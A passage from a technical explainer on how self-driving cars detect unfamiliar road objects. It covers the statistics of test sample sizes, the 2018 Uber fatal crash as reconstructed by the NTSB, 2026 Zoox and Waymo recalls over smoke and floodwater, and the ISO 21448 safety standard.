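Adding classes does best on the first test because the list of classes is a stated range, but it fails the fifth test for the same reason. A ground threshold also implies a range, such as everything more than 5 centimetres above the road, though the figure changes with the roughness of the surface. Artificial bumps suggest a range but don't guarantee it. A foundation model (a large model pretrained on very broad data) probably covers more kinds of object than any other candidate, but its developers can't easily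 list them.

None of the candidate remedies prevents losses at every stage. A detector that scores raw lidar points avoids the errors of ground removal and clustering, but it can't score an object that no beam hit. Class-agnostic detection comes closest because it doesn't depend on naming the object correctly. It also affects behaviour most directly, since a planner can avoid occupied space without a label.

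The "partly" for OOD scores on a new sensor is based on LIDO, which still worked after a change of lidar but needed labelled anomalies from the new sensor to reach its best result. Several candidates get a "partly" for independent objects because researchers tested them on hidden or separately collected scenes, but those scenes came from a few benchmark projects.

The alarm column is the weakest. RGDB's 1.7 false objects a second would be about 6,000 an hour. No experiment measured how many would remain after tracking and planning.

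A combination of candidates could pass more tests than any one of them alone. For example, an occupancy grid could supply the stopping rule, and a foundation model could identify bags and steam that the car may safely ignore. But the developer would have to test the combination as a whole, because the foundation model could cancel a correct alarm from the occupancy grid.

### How many encounters are enough

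Suppose a system misses a share p of the objects in its stated range. The probability that it misses none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high enough to make this probability less than 5%, a test without misses would be surprising, so we can rule out such values of p with 95% confidence. Setting

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. A test with no misses in 300 encounters therefore supports a miss rate of at most 1%, and one with no misses in 3,000 supports at most 0.1%.

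If the system does miss something, the tester needs more encounters to support the same claim:

| Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Encounters needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The tester should choose the number of encounters beforehand. A tester who extends the test after every miss and stops as soon as the result looks good enough can pass a system that doesn't meet the standard.

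A system that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss. At 0.01%, it has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs either a system much better than the standard or a longer test that allows a few misses.

#### Frames are not encounters

A lidar that makes ten scans a second can record the same box 50 times in five seconds, so sixty boxes would provide 3,000 scans. These scans would not be independent encounters, because results for successive scans of one object tend to agree, as with the drain cover described earlier.

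Statisticians often correct for this with an effective sample size,

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of scans per object and ρ is the correlation between results for the same object. If ρ is 1, the 3,000 scans are worth only 60 encounters, and a perfect result supports a miss rate of at most about 5%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 118, and the bound is about 2.5%.

Existing benchmarks provide much weaker evidence if we treat each recording as one encounter. STU's 1,960 validation scans come from 19 recordings, so a perfect result on them would only support the claim that the miss rate is at most about 15%. Even a perfect result on all 70 STU recordings would only lower that limit to about 4%.

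Repeating a test with the same kinds of object adds little evidence about other kinds. Suppose a system detects every object in 100 staged encounters with each of 30 kinds. This is strong evidence about those 30 kinds. But the sample size for judging other kinds is only 30, so the system could still consistently miss up to about 10% of untested kinds.

#### Choosing the encounters

The bound applies only to the population the encounters came from. Encounters with 3,000 cardboard boxes in daylight don't support a claim about black tyres at night. A fleet could wait for natural encounters, but at one relevant object every 1,000 kilometres, it would have to drive 3 million kilometres to collect 3,000 encounters.

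Staged tests are quicker. To keep the builders from choosing the objects, an independent tester could draw them at random from crash reports, such as the Michigan reports described earlier, and keep the selection secret until the test. The sample would still be biased towards objects that cause crashes, and many reports don't identify the object, but the sample would be more varied than one laboratory's collection of props.

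The same calculation works for false alarms. If a car drives for T hours without a needless emergency stop, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such stops is about 3/T per hour. To show at that confidence level that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, the car would have to drive about 3,000 hours without a needless stop. Those hours must be ordinary driving, with the same software and threshold as in the recall test.

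Strictly speaking, the evidence applies only to the software version tested. After an update, the developer can run the new detector on old recordings, which is much cheaper than repeating every drive. But this doesn't show how the car would have moved under the new software. If it had braked earlier, for example, its sensors would have recorded the rest of the scene from different positions.

### The 2018 Uber crash

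On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated driving system was active, with a human operator at the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
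| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Pedestrians and bicycles were both known classes, so the woman wasn't clearly an OOD object. But the system never labeled her correctly, and its response to the changing labels shows what could happen when a system encounters an unfamiliar object.

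The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The more serious failure was in predicting her movement. Whenever her label changed, the program discarded her earlier positions. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" was stationary. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved more than a metre between the second and third rows of the table. Comparing her positions would have shown that she was crossing, whatever her label.

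Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector might not have helped. If it had flagged the woman as unfamiliar and the program had then labelled her "other", the program would have predicted that she would stay where she was. It made this mistake 1.5 seconds before impact, when it planned to steer around her as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path and the car could no longer steer around her as planned.

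The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres an hour. Based on the speeds the NTSB published, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 kilometres an hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force.

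Other safeguards could have prevented the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system to avoid possible radar interference. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing that backup and for supervising its operators poorly.

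After the crash, Uber changed the program to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It also removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the simulated car stopped in time.

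This is good evidence that the new software could handle that scene, but it comes from a single encounter that the developers had already studied. The simulation also tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how the car would have behaved if the woman's label had kept changing. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the braking delay, but at the time it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour on a one-mile loop.

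Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Those trips may have provided plenty of evidence about ordinary traffic, but they don't give a miss rate for people pushing bicycles across the road at night. To calculate that rate, we would need to know how many such people the cars had encountered and how often the operators had intervened.

### Smoke and flood water in 2026

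Two 2026 recalls of driverless taxis help distinguish failures to perceive a hazard from failures to decide how to respond to it. The companies described the recalls in filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

On 20 June, an empty Zoox car drove into the scene of an active fire. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and no traffic cones marked it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with remote guidance. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected cars because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

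This appears to be mainly a perception failure, although Zoox didn't publish a detailed cause. Smoke is difficult for class-agnostic detection because it behaves much like steam. A program that treats steam as harmless because of its shape and motion could treat smoke the same way, even though there may be firefighters behind it.

Zoox released updated software on 15 July, 25 days after the event. In the meantime, it strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. It found no similar event in its records. But the filing doesn't include test results for the update or how many smoky scenes the cars had driven through safely, so we can't calculate a miss rate before or after the update. The problem may also extend beyond smoke. A week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US vehicle safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders,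 according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but continued. The flood in San Antonio swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). The incident led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

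A better OOD score would not have corrected this decision, because the system already had evidence of danger. Its estimate of the water's depth may still have been uncertain, so perception could have contributed to the mistake, but that uncertainty was a reason to stop. Under the braking rule given earlier, if losing the car were 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, a chance of just over 1% that the water was impassable would justify stopping.

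Waymo's first response, on the day of the flood, was to change its cars' maps and add weather restrictions to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. These changes reduce encounters with floodwater without improving the cars' response to it. This approach can work for floods, which are often forecast, but not for unpredictable events such as a sofa falling off a lorry. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

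It can be hard to tell from outside whether a car failed to recognise a hazard or responded to it badly. In another recall that July, Waymo reported that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible causes: giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and failing to recognise the construction zone. To choose the right remedy, investigators need a record of what the system detected, how it predicted the object would move, and which action it selected.

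### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a lidar may work as designed and still not detect a plank. The standard calls such shortcomings functional insufficiencies and defines "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from them. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed circuit.

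ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. A mattress on the road is an unknown hazardous scenario until the developer identifies it. Developers are supposed to find unknown hazards through analysis and testing, then reduce the risk by changing the system or restricting its use. They must also evaluate the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios they haven't identified.

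*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, summarises the standard's two main requirements. The system must behave safely in known scenarios, and the chance of encountering further unsafe scenarios must be sufficiently low. The standard therefore doesn't require proof that a car can handle everything.

Developers define "sufficiently low" with an acceptance criterion. ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives as examples a maximum number of incidents per hour and a limit of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. If X were 1 million, supporting the limit with 95% confidence would take about 3 million kilometres without an accident. The example doesn't specify X, so two developers could choose different values. The draft also includes an annex on setting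 an acceptable rate of false activations for emergency braking, which is missing from the detector benchmarks.

The Good–Turing formula is one way to estimate the chance that the next object a car meets will be of a new kind. If f of the n objects in a random sample are the only examples of their kind, that chance is about f/n. For example, if a fleet records 3,000 objects on the road and 30 are of kinds it recorded only once, about 1% of its future encounters will be with new kinds. The estimate doesn't show whether the car would avoid those objects, and the fleet can only count objects that it detected or that someone later found in the recordings.

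ISO 21448 also covers the period after release, when developers have to monitor vehicles on the road and resolve new safety problems. The Zoox and Waymo recalls show why this matters, since both companies discovered the problem in service. But monitoring based on the car's own alarms can overlook the objects the car misses, so developers also need evidence such as collisions, reports from the public, and random samples of recordings in which the car raised no alarm.
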